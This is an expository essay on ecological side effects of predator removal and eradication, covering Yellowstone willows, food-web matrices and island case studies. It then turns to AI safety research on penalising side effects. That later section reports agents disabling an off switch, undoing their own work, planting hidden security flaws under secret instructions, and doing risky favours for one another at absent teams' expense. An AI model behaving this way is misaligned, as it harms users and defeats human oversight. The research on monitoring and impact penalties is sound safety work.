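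Ripple, Beschta and colleagues (2025), in *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction*, reached a very different conclusion from the same willows. They used height measurements of unfenced plants that Hobbs's team had published in *Twenty years of Salix height in response to experimental manipulation of browsing* (2023). Average height rose from 92 cm in 2001 to 192 cm in 2020. They then estimated the volume of each plant's crown, *V*, in cubic metres, from its height, *h*, in metres. Their formula is equivalent to

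*V = 0.31 × h³·²⁵*

Doubling a willow's height multiplies its estimated volume by 9.5. Average volume rose sixteenfold, from 0.3 to 4.8 cubic metres, partly because the tallest plants dominate the average. Ripple's team called this a relatively strong trophic cascade, larger by their corrected figure than about 98% of the effects in a worldwide review.

Volume is reasonable to estimate, since a wider bush provides more nesting space and shade. The use of volume also explains much of the disagreement, because the same growth doubles height and increases volume sixteenfold.

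Cooper, who helped run the experiment, and three other researchers challenge the estimate in *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction* (MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). They call the formula circular because its creators calculated each plant's volume partly from its height. The objection is half right, because the formula adds no new evidence that the willows grew and its close fit to the data partly results from that calculation. But its creators also measured each plant's width, and if taller willows were no wider, volume would rise only in proportion to height.

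The choice of plots is a more serious problem, because only three of the 22 plots measured in 2020 had measurements from 2001. If willows in the other 19 were already larger in 2001 than those measured that year, part of the sixteenfold increase comes from comparing different places. The formula's creators had also warned against using it on moderately or heavily browsed willows, which are often misshapen. MacNulty and colleagues (2024) also found a sampling problem with aspens: measuring only the five tallest young trees in each stand overestimated their response to the wolves.

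Ripple's team points out that their data start several years after the wolves returned, so they may have missed some early growth. The total recovery could therefore be larger than they estimated. But even an accurate figure for growth would not show how much of it the wolves caused, because people hunted the same elk outside the park, and cougars and bears killed some too.

Ripple's team also describes a site where unfenced willows averaged 165 cm in 2020 and fenced ones 195 cm. They take the small difference as a sign of a strong cascade, since willows that animals could reach had grown almost as tall as protected ones. But a water shortage could produce the same result by stunting both.

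The two sides disagree about the size of the cascade, but Ripple's team also describes Yellowstone as a case of hysteresis, in which the loss of beavers and the deepening of streams hold back the willows even after predators have returned. The evidence best supports a partial and uneven recovery, to which wolves contributed an unknown amount. Hobbs does not rule out a full recovery over the next 40 years, so it is too early to say whether the old state cannot return or is only slow to do so.

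Yellowstone is unusual mainly because people have studied it so closely. Chris Wilmers and colleagues reviewed about 170 works on large predators in North America and found clear evidence of trophic cascades only in limited circumstances, according to Inside Climate News' *Reintroduced Carnivores’ Impacts on Ecosystems Are Still Coming Into Focus* (2025). One cascade was on Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior, where wolves reduced the moose population and trees grew taller. Across most of the mainland, human hunting affected elk and deer numbers more than wolves did. Alston and colleagues (2019), in *Reciprocity in Restoration Ecology*, found no study that rigorously tested whether returning a large predator reverses the effects of losing it.

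Wilmers's university, UC Santa Cruz (2025), concludes that preventing the loss of predators is better than trying to restore them. Acting early may help where the damage has already begun. *Rapid riparian ecosystem decline in Rocky Mountain National Park* (2025) reports that the area of tall willows in the Colorado park shrank by more than 90% between 1999 and 2019, and that elk and recently introduced moose probably played a pivotal role. Grassland has largely replaced the willows and appears stable. But previously browsed willows inside fences there grew by up to 500%, a much better response than fences alone produced in Yellowstone. This may be because the Colorado willows had declined recently, whereas Yellowstone's streams had gone without beavers for half a century before the experimental fences went up. Differences in groundwater between the two parks could also explain the result.

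## Can side effects be predicted and planned around?

Managers have to choose an action before they can see its side effects. Knowing that rabbits "might increase" is little help unless they also know how likely the increase is and how it would affect the rest of the ecosystem. Ecologists have tried to estimate both with mathematical models of food webs. The method is simple, but it needs measurements that hardly anyone has.

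### From direct effects to long-run responses

For forecasting, the community matrix of direct effects, *A*, must also include each species' effect on itself, which is normally negative because crowded animals breed less or die sooner. Let *x* be the list of population sizes and *r* the list of rates at which each species would grow if it were alone and scarce. In the generalised Lotka–Volterra model, the standard set of equations for interacting populations, the populations stop changing when

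*r + Ax = 0, so x = −A⁻¹r*

Here *A⁻¹* is the inverse of *A*, the matrix that undoes multiplication by *A*. A press perturbation adds a lasting amount *p* to the growth rate of one species, and *p* is negative for a cull. The populations then settle at −*A⁻¹*(*r* + *p*), a shift of −*A⁻¹p*. Each column of −*A⁻¹* gives how every species responds to a press on one species, including all indirect effects.

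Take the cats, rats and birds again. Set each species' effect on itself to −1, and for simplicity ignore the effect of prey on the number of cats. The matrix *A* is then:

| Direct effect on | of cats | of rats | of birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rats | −*c* | −1 | 0 |
| Birds | −*b* | −*a* | −1 |

and −*A⁻¹* is:

| Long-run response of | to a press on cats | to a press on rats | to a press on birds |
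|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rats | −*c* | 1 | 0 |
| Birds | *ac* − *b* | −*a* | 1 |

Culling cats reverses the signs in the cats' column. Rats gain *c* and birds change by *b* − *ac*, so birds benefit only if *b* is greater than *ac*, as before.

In the Lotka–Volterra model, mathematics of this kind is exact even for large changes, as long as no species dies out, so Justus's objection that it strictly applies only to tiny changes does not hold there. Liang (2026), in *Mutual Linearity in Nonlinear Population Dynamics*, extends the result to cases where a species does die out. Whatever managers do to one species' growth, the other populations move along the same straight line. When a species disappears, the line bends because effects no longer pass through that species, and Liang gives a formula for the new direction.

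Two points determine a straight line, so two measurements can replace the matrix. Suppose an island has 100 cats, 1,000 rats and 5,000 petrels. Staff hold the cats at 50, and the other populations settle at 1,200 rats and 4,800 petrels. The model then predicts 1,400 rats and 4,600 petrels with no cats, without anyone measuring *a*, *b* or *c*. But petrels can take decades to settle, so a partial cull is a poor trial for seabirds, though a reasonable one for fast-breeding species. The line also becomes a curve if each cat's catch levels off as prey increases, as it does in Fan and colleagues' equations.

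### When nobody knows the strengths

Suppose managers know that cats eat rats and birds and that rats eat birds, but have no idea how strong these effects are. Treat the strengths of the three effects, *a*, *b* and *c*, as numbers between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. For any given *a* and *c*, the chance that *b* exceeds *ac* is 1 − *ac*. The average of *ac* is ½ × ½ = ¼, so the birds gain from removing the cats with probability ¾.

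That figure combines two different situations. If cats do the birds more direct harm than rats do, the birds always gain, because *ac* can't be larger than *a*. If rats do more direct harm, the birds have only a one in two chance of gaining. Knowing which predator does more direct harm would therefore help a manager predict the outcome, even without exact values.

The answer also depends on what "no idea" means. If the strengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, so that they are as likely to fall below 0.1 as above it, the birds in the same web now gain with probability 5/6.

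Larger webs have far more paths. If every species affects every other, the number of paths from one given species to another that pass through no species twice is 16 in a web of five species and 109,601 in a web of ten. Real webs have fewer links, but paths of opposite sign are still common. In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis found that even when he knew each direct effect to within a factor of ten, the long-run results of a press were highly indeterminate, both in which species would increase and in which interactions mattered most. He also warned that short experiments are a poor guide to long-run effects.

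The problem isn't peculiar to ecology. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) describes it in networks in general.

### Testing thousands of possible webs

Qualitative modelling tries to get round the missing numbers by asking which results hold across most of the values they might have. Raymond, McInnes and colleagues (2011), in *Qualitative modelling of invasive species eradication on subantarctic Macquarie Island*, used it to forecast the effects of removing the rabbits, rats and mice. Dana Bergstrom, who had led the study blaming the cat removal for the rabbit boom, was one of the team. The method generally goes like this:

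1. Modellers draw the web, marking each direct effect as positive or negative. If they aren't sure that a link exists, they can include it in some versions and leave it out of others.
2. A computer gives every link a random strength, which produces one possible community matrix.
3. They discard the matrix if it is unstable, meaning that the populations would not return to balance after a small disturbance.
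4. They apply the planned press and record whether each species increases or decreases.
5. They repeat this thousands of times and count the signs.

The third step removes webs that could not have lasted. Suppose rats and mice each have an effect of −0.5 on themselves and −0.8 on each other. Any small advantage one species gains then grows until the other dies out. Since both live on the island, the modellers reject that matrix. They can also reject any web that contradicts their observations, such as one in which fewer rabbits lead to less grass. *Comprehensive evaluation of model uncertainty in qualitative network analyses* (Melbourne-Thomas, Wotherspoon and colleagues, 2012) treats such models in Bayesian terms, as beliefs that modellers revise using evidence.

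If the seabirds increase in 90% of the surviving webs, that figure is a share of the webs the modellers thought possible, not a success rate on real islands. It changes if they draw the web or choose the interaction strengths differently.

For Macquarie, the models strongly supported removing all three pests together. When the team simulated removing only one or two, the damage to native species generally continued. Other forecasts can be set against what happened:

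| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Tall tussock grass recovers | It recovered quickly |
| Burrowing and surface-nesting seabirds recover | Burrowing petrels have increased; the evidence for albatrosses is still early |
| Mice may survive the eradication | Staff eradicated them |
| Redpolls and starlings may increase | Nobody has measured this |

The method predicted the grass's recovery well, but this is a weak test because most people would expect grass to grow back once the rabbits that ate it were gone. The seabirds are an even weaker test because grey petrels had begun to return a decade before the baiting.

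Pyper reports in *Subantarctic islands in the spotlight* that mice survived in nearly half of Raymond's simulations of the full eradication. Rats were thought to suppress mice on parts of the island, so removing the rats would help any mice that remained. Mice had also survived more often than rats in eradications elsewhere. A forecast of roughly even odds is consistent with either outcome. But the models may well have overstated the risk that mice would survive, because they treated eradication as sustained pressure that lowers a species' growth, while the campaign was designed to reach every last animal.

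The forecast for redpolls and starlings would have been the best test, because it was specific and far from obvious.

A food-web model also misses non-target mortality, such as the poisoning of Macquarie's gulls and skuas, unless someone adds the poison to the diagram.

### Cats and rats on Christmas Island

Modellers had a chance to forecast a side effect and then watch for it on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. Staff have been removing cats there since 2010, and since 2017 they have aimed to remove every feral cat. They can't currently eradicate the island's black rats because land crabs interfere with the traps and take the bait.

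Han, Kristensen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting the ecosystem-wide impacts of eradication with limited information*, first sampled possible webs and counted the results, but the answers were too ambiguous to act on. They then tried a Boolean method, which finds combinations of responses that the web can't produce and turns them into rules, such as "if rats increase, this bird declines". The method uses no probabilities, so it avoids having to decide which interaction strengths are likely, the choice that changed the birds' chances from ¾ to 5/6 above.

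Judging by the rules, controlling cats alone was risky for native species, and controlling rats as well would reduce the risk. Han and colleagues advised managers to concentrate rat control where the most valued vulnerable species live. This advice is useful, but managers can't work out how likely the harm is from rules about what is possible.

Field data are reassuring so far for one of those species, the red-tailed tropicbird, an endangered seabird that nests on the ground. Willacy, Legge and McDonald-Madden (2025) compiled nest records for the species in *Act for the best, prepare for the worst*.

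| Share of tropicbird nests | Before cat control | After cat control began |
|---|---|---|
| Failed for any reason | 69% on average | 37% on average |
| Lost to cats | 35% (2007), 43% (2009) | 0% (2017), 2% (2018) |
| Lost to rats | 6% (2007), 7% (2009) | 0% (2017), 6% (2018) |

By 2018, staff had reduced the island's cats by about 80%. Cameras recorded slightly more rat activity at nests, but rats did not destroy more nests. The cat and rat figures come from small samples of 30 to 48 nests a season, and a 2008 study attributed only 1% of losses to cats but left most failures unexplained. Still, the fall in total nest failures is large.

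Willacy and colleagues then estimated what share of nests rats would have to destroy to cancel the benefit. They used a population viability analysis, which repeatedly simulates births, deaths and bad years to estimate how likely a population is to survive. In their model, the tropicbirds start to decline if rats destroy 40% of nests. At 50%, fewer than 50 birds remain after 66 years, and above 70%, the population falls that low in 17 years. They suggest that managers begin rat control if losses to rats stay above 40% for a period such as five years, or reach 60% once.

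A trigger like this suits an uncertain forecast, because managers only have to agree in advance on what to measure and how to respond. But the 40% trigger looks too high, and may be twice what it should be. At the rates in the paper, 100 pairs lay about 81 eggs a year, and 28 of the 200 adults (14%) die. About 74% of year-old birds survive to breeding age, so the colony needs 38 yearlings a year to replace its losses. That requires 47% of nests to succeed, whereas Willacy and colleagues put the minimum at 30%. Other causes already destroy about a third of nests, so by this arithmetic rats could take only about 20% of nests before the population shrank. Rats take well below that now, and the case for removing cats still holds.

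*Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control* estimates that rats would have to increase substantially before they did as much harm as the cats had done. Its model needs only data such as how much food the predators require and which prey they prefer, so it is practical on islands without long records.

This evidence does not show that rats are harmless to every bird. Willacy, Legge and McDonald-Madden (2021) point out in *Will feral cat control on Christmas Island lead to an increase* that cats and rats also prey on the Christmas Island thrush. A tropicbird, which weighs 600–800 grams, may be better able to defend a nest than the thrush.

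### Ensembles of population models

To predict how much a species will change and how soon, rather than only whether it will increase or decrease, modellers build an ensemble, a large set of complete population models with different parameter values, and run them all forward in time. Pascal and Vollert's *EEMtoolbox*, free software released in 2025, can build ensembles from several kinds of equation or from equations that users write.

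The usual procedure keeps only models in which all the species coexist in a stable balance. Vollert, Drovandi and Adams (2024) object in *Ecosystem knowledge should replace coexistence and stability assumptions in ecological network modelling* that conservation agencies mostly work in places that are far from balanced. Invasive species are still spreading, the climate is changing, and a population that looks steady may be slowly declining toward collapse. Requiring stability can therefore exclude the models that best describe these places. The same objection applies to discarding unstable webs in qualitative modelling.

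Their alternative uses what local people and field staff already know. An expert might say that a park has held between 200 and 600 dingoes for the past ten years, and that the population never doubled in a month. The modellers keep only the models that stay within those limits, and assume nothing about what happens afterwards. In their examples, this changed the forecasts considerably, including the expected response to management. That is a good reason to distrust an ensemble built only on stability, but showing that the new forecasts are more accurate would require comparing them with real populations.

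In *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions*, Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues (2024) compared model forecasts with laboratory records from 110 tiny ecosystems. Each ecosystem had three to five species of single-celled animals, which other researchers had counted every day for 19 days. The team found 500 Lotka–Volterra models for each ecosystem that fitted the counts about equally well, then used the first 18 days to forecast the last. In every ecosystem, each of the 50 best models missed the true number for at least one species by more than 25%.

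Next, they simulated a lasting reduction of one species at a time. They called a forecast ambiguous if fewer than 85% of the models gave the same sign, and 91% were ambiguous. The models were inconsistent even about which species were competitors and which were predator and prey.

The cause is the number of unknowns. A five-species model has five growth rates, 25 interaction strengths and five starting populations, so the modellers have to estimate 35 numbers from 19 days of counts. Many different combinations of those numbers will fit the counts.

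The paper's title claims more than the experiment tested, because nobody reduced a species in the 110 ecosystems. The researchers showed that the models' predictions about such a reduction conflicted, but did not test how often the majority prediction was right. It is also hard to learn what a disturbance will do by watching undisturbed populations, so a trial removal should be more informative.

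Adams, Sisson and colleagues (2020), in *Informing management decisions for ecological networks*, are more optimistic. They fitted models to simulated data and used them to predict whether removing one species would help or harm another. The models were right more than 70% of the time, and better monitoring could raise that figure. Guessing would be right half the time, so the advantage is modest, but it is still useful to a manager who must decide anyway. However, Adams's team generated their data with the same kind of equations that they fitted to it, and real ecosystems may not follow those equations. Lubiana Botelho's team criticise this practice for making the models look better than they are.

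Holt, Dwyer and Lester (2025), in *Structural model sensitivity alters predictions and affects management decision-making ability*, found that the choice of equations changes both the forecasts and the decisions based on them. Baker and Bode, in *Recent advances of quantitative modelling to support invasive species eradication on islands*, add that many eradication models come without any analysis of uncertainty and are therefore overconfident. An ensemble whose members disagree at least reveals this uncertainty, which makes it more useful than a single model with a confident prediction.

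### Moose, wolves and caribou

Theory has made better predictions when the question was narrower. In western Canada, woodland caribou suffer from apparent competition, in which moose and deer support wolves and cougars that also kill caribou. Reducing the number of moose should eventually reduce the number of wolves, but hungry wolves may kill more caribou in the meantime.

Suppose 30 wolves each kill an average of 0.3 caribou a year, or nine in all. Hunters then remove two-thirds of the moose in one season. The wolves spend more time searching for prey, and each kills 0.6 caribou a year, so the total doubles to 18. Once hunger has reduced the pack to ten wolves, they kill six a year, fewer than at the start. A small herd might not survive the years in between. If hunters reduce the moose slowly, wolf numbers can fall at nearly the same pace, which avoids most of the dangerous period.

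Serrouya and colleagues reached this conclusion with predator–prey models in 2015 and compared it with two real declines in prey. When a severe winter suddenly killed many deer, cougars took a year or two to decline and killed more caribou in the meantime. The caribou population fell by 40%. When managers used hunting to reduce moose gradually, wolves declined without turning to caribou, and the largest caribou group stabilised.

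Two cases with different predators are not a controlled experiment, and something else could have affected either herd. But the models specifically predicted speed as well as direction, and both cases fitted the prediction. The researchers also had only three kinds of animal to consider, and the link between each pair was well understood. Making forecasts like this is much more promising than trying to predict everything on an island at once.

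### Moving the eagles before removing the pigs

The managers of Santa Cruz Island, off California, had a similar problem but less room for error, because golden eagles had nearly wiped out the island's foxes. The eagles fed mainly on feral pigs. If the pigs were removed, the eagles could easily kill the remaining foxes before starving or leaving. In 2003 Courchamp and two colleagues published a model that forecast this danger, and argued that the eagles had to be removed too.

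Golden eagles are legally protected and difficult to catch. Between 1999 and 2006, teams trapped more than 40 on the northern Channel Islands and moved them to the mainland, while others bred foxes in captivity. Hunters began clearing the pigs in 2005, after most of the eagles were gone. The foxes recovered, and in 2016 the US government took them off the endangered species list.

Success alone doesn't prove the forecast right, since the foxes might have survived without the extra work. Better evidence comes from a pair of eagles that evaded capture. *Does the order of invasive species removal matter?* compared prey remains in eagle nests from before and after the pig eradication and found that this pair ate more foxes once the pigs were gone. If dozens of eagles had done the same, the result would probably have been disastrous.

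Whether to remove the larger predator or its prey first therefore depends on the food web. In the cat, rat and bird matrix, removing the rats first eliminates the term *ac*, so removing the cats later gives the birds the full benefit *b*. But that matrix leaves out the possibility that cats will hunt more birds when they have no rats to eat, the same kind of danger that the eagles posed to the foxes. If managers don't know which effect is stronger, the safest plan is to remove both species at once, as Raymond's models suggested for Macquarie. Where that is impossible, as on Christmas Island, managers can control the remaining predator around the most vulnerable nests.

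### Cordgrass and rails in San Francisco Bay

Side effects from lost shelter are easier to foresee, because people can see where the animals live. In the mid-1970s, the US Army Corps of Engineers planted an East Coast cordgrass in San Francisco Bay to reclaim marshland. It interbred with the native cordgrass, and the hybrid spread over roughly 800 acres. Crews began eradicating the hybrid in 2005 and had removed about 92% of it by 2014, according to the University of Delaware. By then the California clapper rail, an endangered bird found only in the bay, depended on the hybrid for nesting cover.

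Adam Lampert of UC Davis and colleagues modelled the eradication of the hybrid together with the restoration of the native grass. In their model, either job alone would best be done as fast as possible, but the best plan for both was to remove the hybrid less intensively over a longer period. High Country News' *The cordgrass and the clapper rail* describes the sequence, in which crews gradually clear the hybrid while planting clumps of native grass, and remove the last of the hybrid only once the native meadows are well established. The plan requires a budget that lets managers move spending between years, which public agencies often don't have.

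The model's results don't support leaving the hybrid alone, and the advice came after crews had already cleared some marshes. In a similar conflict in the south-western United States, officials instead cancelled the eradication of tamarisk, an invasive tree, in areas where endangered willow flycatchers were nesting in it, according to UC Davis' *When eradicating invasive species threatens endangered species recovery*. Cancelling protects the birds now but leaves them dependent on a tree that managers would rather not have. Replacing the shelter before removing the invasive plant is slower and more expensive, but it could solve both problems.

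Alan Hastings, one of Lampert's co-authors, says in Innovations Report's *Eradicating invasive species sometimes threatens endangered ones*, "Just thinking from a single-species standpoint doesn't work." Removing a species slowly helps when the species provides food or shelter that something else can replace in time. But a slow campaign against cats or rats may never finish, because the survivors breed, as the cats did in Russell's simulations.

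### How long is it worth waiting for a better forecast?

Raymond and colleagues warn that delaying action to collect more data is often impractical or inadvisable. On Marion Island, cats would have killed hundreds of thousands of seabirds in each year of delay.

The cat, rat and bird example gives a rough idea of the trade-off between acting now and studying first. If managers always remove the cats, the birds gain *b* − *ac*, which averages ½ − ¼ = 0.25. Suppose instead that a perfect study reveals all three strengths, and managers remove the cats only if the birds will benefit. The average gain rises to 11/36, or about 0.31, an improvement of 22%. If the benefits build up evenly over 50 years, a nine-year delay cancels the improvement. A longer study would leave the birds worse off on average than removing the cats immediately.

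Real studies are far from perfect, so they justify a shorter delay than perfect ones would. More accurate forecasts also don't always lead to better decisions. *The Forecast Trap* (2022) uses classic examples from fisheries to show that choosing the model with the most accurate forecasts can lead to smaller stocks or catches, even as the manager becomes more confident in that model. Several models can describe the past equally well but recommend different actions.

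Averages are a bad guide, though, when one possible result is extinction. An average lets gains on one island offset losses on another, but a species that lives in only one place has no other population to offset its loss. The managers of Santa Cruz were right to spend years catching eagles before they started removing the pigs. On Christmas Island, by contrast, the tropicbirds number more than 3,000 and live for many years, so staff have time to notice if rats become a serious problem. Staff could start removing cats without a reliable forecast, as long as someone keeps checking the nests.

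## Could an AI system be penalised for side effects, and would that have helped here?

A better forecast protects a species only if the decision-maker gives that species some weight. An AI system might predict exactly how rabbits would strip an island of plants once the cats were gone, and still remove only the cats, because it was scored on birds and money but not plants. AI safety researchers have therefore looked for a way to make systems avoid changing the rest of the world without having to list everything in it.

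*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. Its designers could subtract points for a broken vase, but they would also have to think of electrical sockets, walls and everything else the robot might damage. Like the forest system that fells the oaks for one more deer, the robot may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

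Amodei and colleagues thought a general solution might be possible because knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is cleaning or painting. They also expected side effects to be harmful on average, since the present state of the world may already reflect what people want. Although this is reasonable to assume about an office, it is a poor assumption about an island full of introduced rats that people want removed.

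AI researchers also use "side effect" a little differently from conservationists. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, count only effects that would still occur if the system found the best possible plan for its reward. Such effects come from a flawed reward, and the system may predict them accurately even though its designers did not. On Macquarie, by contrast, the managers cared about the vegetation but misjudged how long their virus supply would last.

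### When an incomplete objective must end badly

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, leaving things out of an objective always does harm eventually. In their model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, and their utility *U* rises with each. A constraint, *C(s) ≤ 0*, limits which states *s* are possible. *C* also rises with each attribute, so increasing any of them uses up part of a shared budget. The system maximises a fixed score that rises with only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*.

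If the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its score will be at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to increase an attribute that the score includes. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises each to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero, so utility is only 14.1. Utility can rise for a while before it falls, so early results may look good.

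Their main theorem is stronger. Maximising an incomplete score will eventually push people's utility below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, a world pushed far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, which is usually true when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Choosing different attributes for the score does not help, as long as it still omits some and never changes.

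### Food webs only partly fit the theorem

The assumption of a shared budget fits food webs worst. It implies that destroying any omitted species makes room for more of the favoured one. Removing oaks that take up pasture may make room for more deer, but removing the grass that deer eat does not, so a system that maximised deer indefinitely would have to keep the grass. Similarly, a fishery that aims for the maximum sustainable yield has to leave fish in the sea to breed.

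Eradications also stop when the last target animal is dead, whereas the theorem assumes that the system keeps optimising until it reaches the limit. In the count by Jones and colleagues, native animals benefited from eradications far more often than they were harmed. The theorem allows for early gains like these, but it gives no reason to expect a later collapse if the work stops once no cats are left.

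The assumptions about value fit better, though they need some adjustment. People want fewer rats, but the absence of rats can be used as the attribute. More of a native species is not always better either, as the Kaibab's deer showed. Since a population can't fall below zero, the theorem applies only if people regard its loss as bad enough to outweigh the gains. Many people would see the loss of Maria Island's penguins that way, but few would include the condor louse.

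Fisheries come closest to meeting the conditions. Demand for fish has no natural end, and a seabird can't eat a fish that a boat has landed. On Macquarie, by contrast, nobody was trading plants for progress towards the target, because losing vegetation did not help anyone remove cats. A system might trade plants for a better score if the score also counted money, because leaving the rabbits alone is cheaper.

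Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined one remedy in which the system holds constant every attribute that its score omits, so any gain in the score is a real gain for people. In a food web, this would rule out most management, because changing one species usually changes others.

People could instead revise the score at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the system might ruin an omitted attribute at once for a trivial gain, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. But if the system wastes no resources, and its score always contains the attributes that matter most to people per unit of the budget, small enough steps are guaranteed to help. Combining revision with holding the other attributes constant leads, in theory, to the best possible state.

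Conservationists often can't work in small steps and check the results quickly. In Russell's simulations, culling cats slowly did not save the birds, and the harm from Little Barrier's rats took years to show.

### Subtracting points for impact

An impact measure is a less strict version of holding everything constant. It lets the system change its surroundings, but at a price:

*total score = R(s) − λ × d(s, b)*

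*R(s)* is the reward for the task in state *s*, *b* is a baseline state, and *d* measures how far *s* is from *b*. The number *λ* (lambda) sets the penalty for each unit of difference.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains how a penalty can separate side effects from intended effects. A robot can easily walk round a vase, so a moderate penalty is enough to protect the vase. It has to break eggs to make an omelette, but a large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking them.

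The most obvious baseline is the world's starting state, but it gives a system a reason to prevent all change, including change the system did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a tiny simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Under most of the penalties that used this baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt.

The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so keeping it whole counts as a deviation. With many versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back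 on the belt. A conservation system with the same flaw might remove the cats to earn its reward and then bring some back.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compared each action with doing nothing for that one step, so the agent is penalised once for each effect and gains nothing by undoing it. Lindner and colleagues object that undoing an effect is sometimes what people want. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it, so that the wind does not knock over a vase indoors. With the one-step baseline, the robot is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Controlling rabbits after removing the cats is like closing the door, and this baseline gives a system no credit for it.

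### Two ways to measure the change

Krakovna and colleagues measured change by what the system could no longer bring about. Their measure, relative reachability, is

*d(s, b) = (1/N) × Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)*

The sum runs over all *N* possible states *x*. The value of *reach(s, x)* is 1 if the world is already in state *x*, and 0 if the system can't get there from *s*. Otherwise, the value is lower the more steps it takes to get there, unless the designers choose to ignore delay.

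A room with two vases, each whole or broken, has four possible states. If delay doesn't matter, an agent can reach all four while both vases are whole. Breaking one leaves two reachable, for a penalty of 2/4, and breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 3/4. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for the first vase, so breaking the second adds no further penalty.

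Turner and colleagues generalised the idea as attainable utility preservation. They give the system a set of extra goals, and penalise it for changing how well it could achieve them:

*score = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)*

*Qᵢ(s, a)* is the most the system could expect to score on extra goal *i* if it took action *a* now, and *∅* means doing nothing. Suppose the system could score 10 on each of two extra goals if it did nothing, but 4 and 13 if it felled a wood. The penalty for felling the wood would be *λ* × (6 + 3)/20, or 0.45*λ*.

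This formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty for losses alone would not discourage a system from disabling its off switch. A system can achieve almost any goal better if people cannot switch it off.

### Tests in small simulated worlds

The early tests used gridworlds, in which an agent moves around a small board of squares. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a test in which a box is in the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. Krakovna and colleagues found that both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the longer route. With the one-step baseline, the agent also left the sushi alone and kept the rescued vase safe under both measures.

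Turner and colleagues ran five such tests, including one with an off switch and one with a person in the way, and their agent passed them all. An agent with relative reachability failed two: it disabled the off switch in one and put the vase back on the belt in the other. Turner and colleagues attributed the failures to that agent's baseline and to its penalising only losses, and expected it to pass all five with their choices for both. The extra goals in these tests were random, and as few as five were enough. They took this as evidence that abilities are correlated, so protecting the ability to pursue arbitrary goals also tends to protect the one that people care about.

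These worlds were far simpler than an island. Each was designed around one side effect, and the agent that passed every test had a perfect model of what its actions would do. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder setting based on the Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so one disturbance can spread. Agents trained only to score points did well but tended to cause large side effects. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), an agent using attainable utility preservation with a single extra goal left the surrounding green cells intact.

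### Newer versions for language-model agents

Researchers have mostly looked for side effects when testing language-model agents rather than when training them, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to control such agents as they work. Several weaker models score each action that the agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the ones they give to a cautious default action. After each step, the method also adjusts *λ*:

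*new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)*

In the simplest case, the loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not. *α* is the rate of harm that people will accept, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. With *η* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.15, a harmful action raises *λ* by 0.085 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015.

In a text adventure game, this method reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with about the same reward. It reduced performance more in a set of 300 programming tasks, where the agent had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in about half of its most thorough solutions. With a 5% limit, the method accepted flawed solutions in 5.0% of tasks instead of 55.0%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, little better than the 12.0% achieved by always choosing the cautious default.

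Adjusting *λ* in this way suits decisions that recur often and have quick results, whereas an agency removes an island's cats only once and may wait years to see the results. Overman and Bayati say that their method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. The method also assumes that the default action does no harm, but leaving the cats on Marion Island did cause harm.

Other researchers penalise particular kinds of harm. *RLVP* (2026) reports that penalising destructive actions that a program can verify made them six times rarer, without making the agent passive. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do favours for one another at the expense of absent teams. A penalty reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but agents also granted fewer favours (70.5%, down from 77.5%). A rule against destructive actions is hard to write for a food web,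 because whether removing a cat does damage depends on the rabbits.

### Three plans for an island

The effect of a penalty depends heavily on what it counts. In an invented example, a system has to choose among three plans for an island. The numbers below are scores on a common scale.

| Plan | Birds | Vegetation | Cats | Rabbits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 80 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
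| Remove cats | 60 | 30 | 0 | 150 | 5 |
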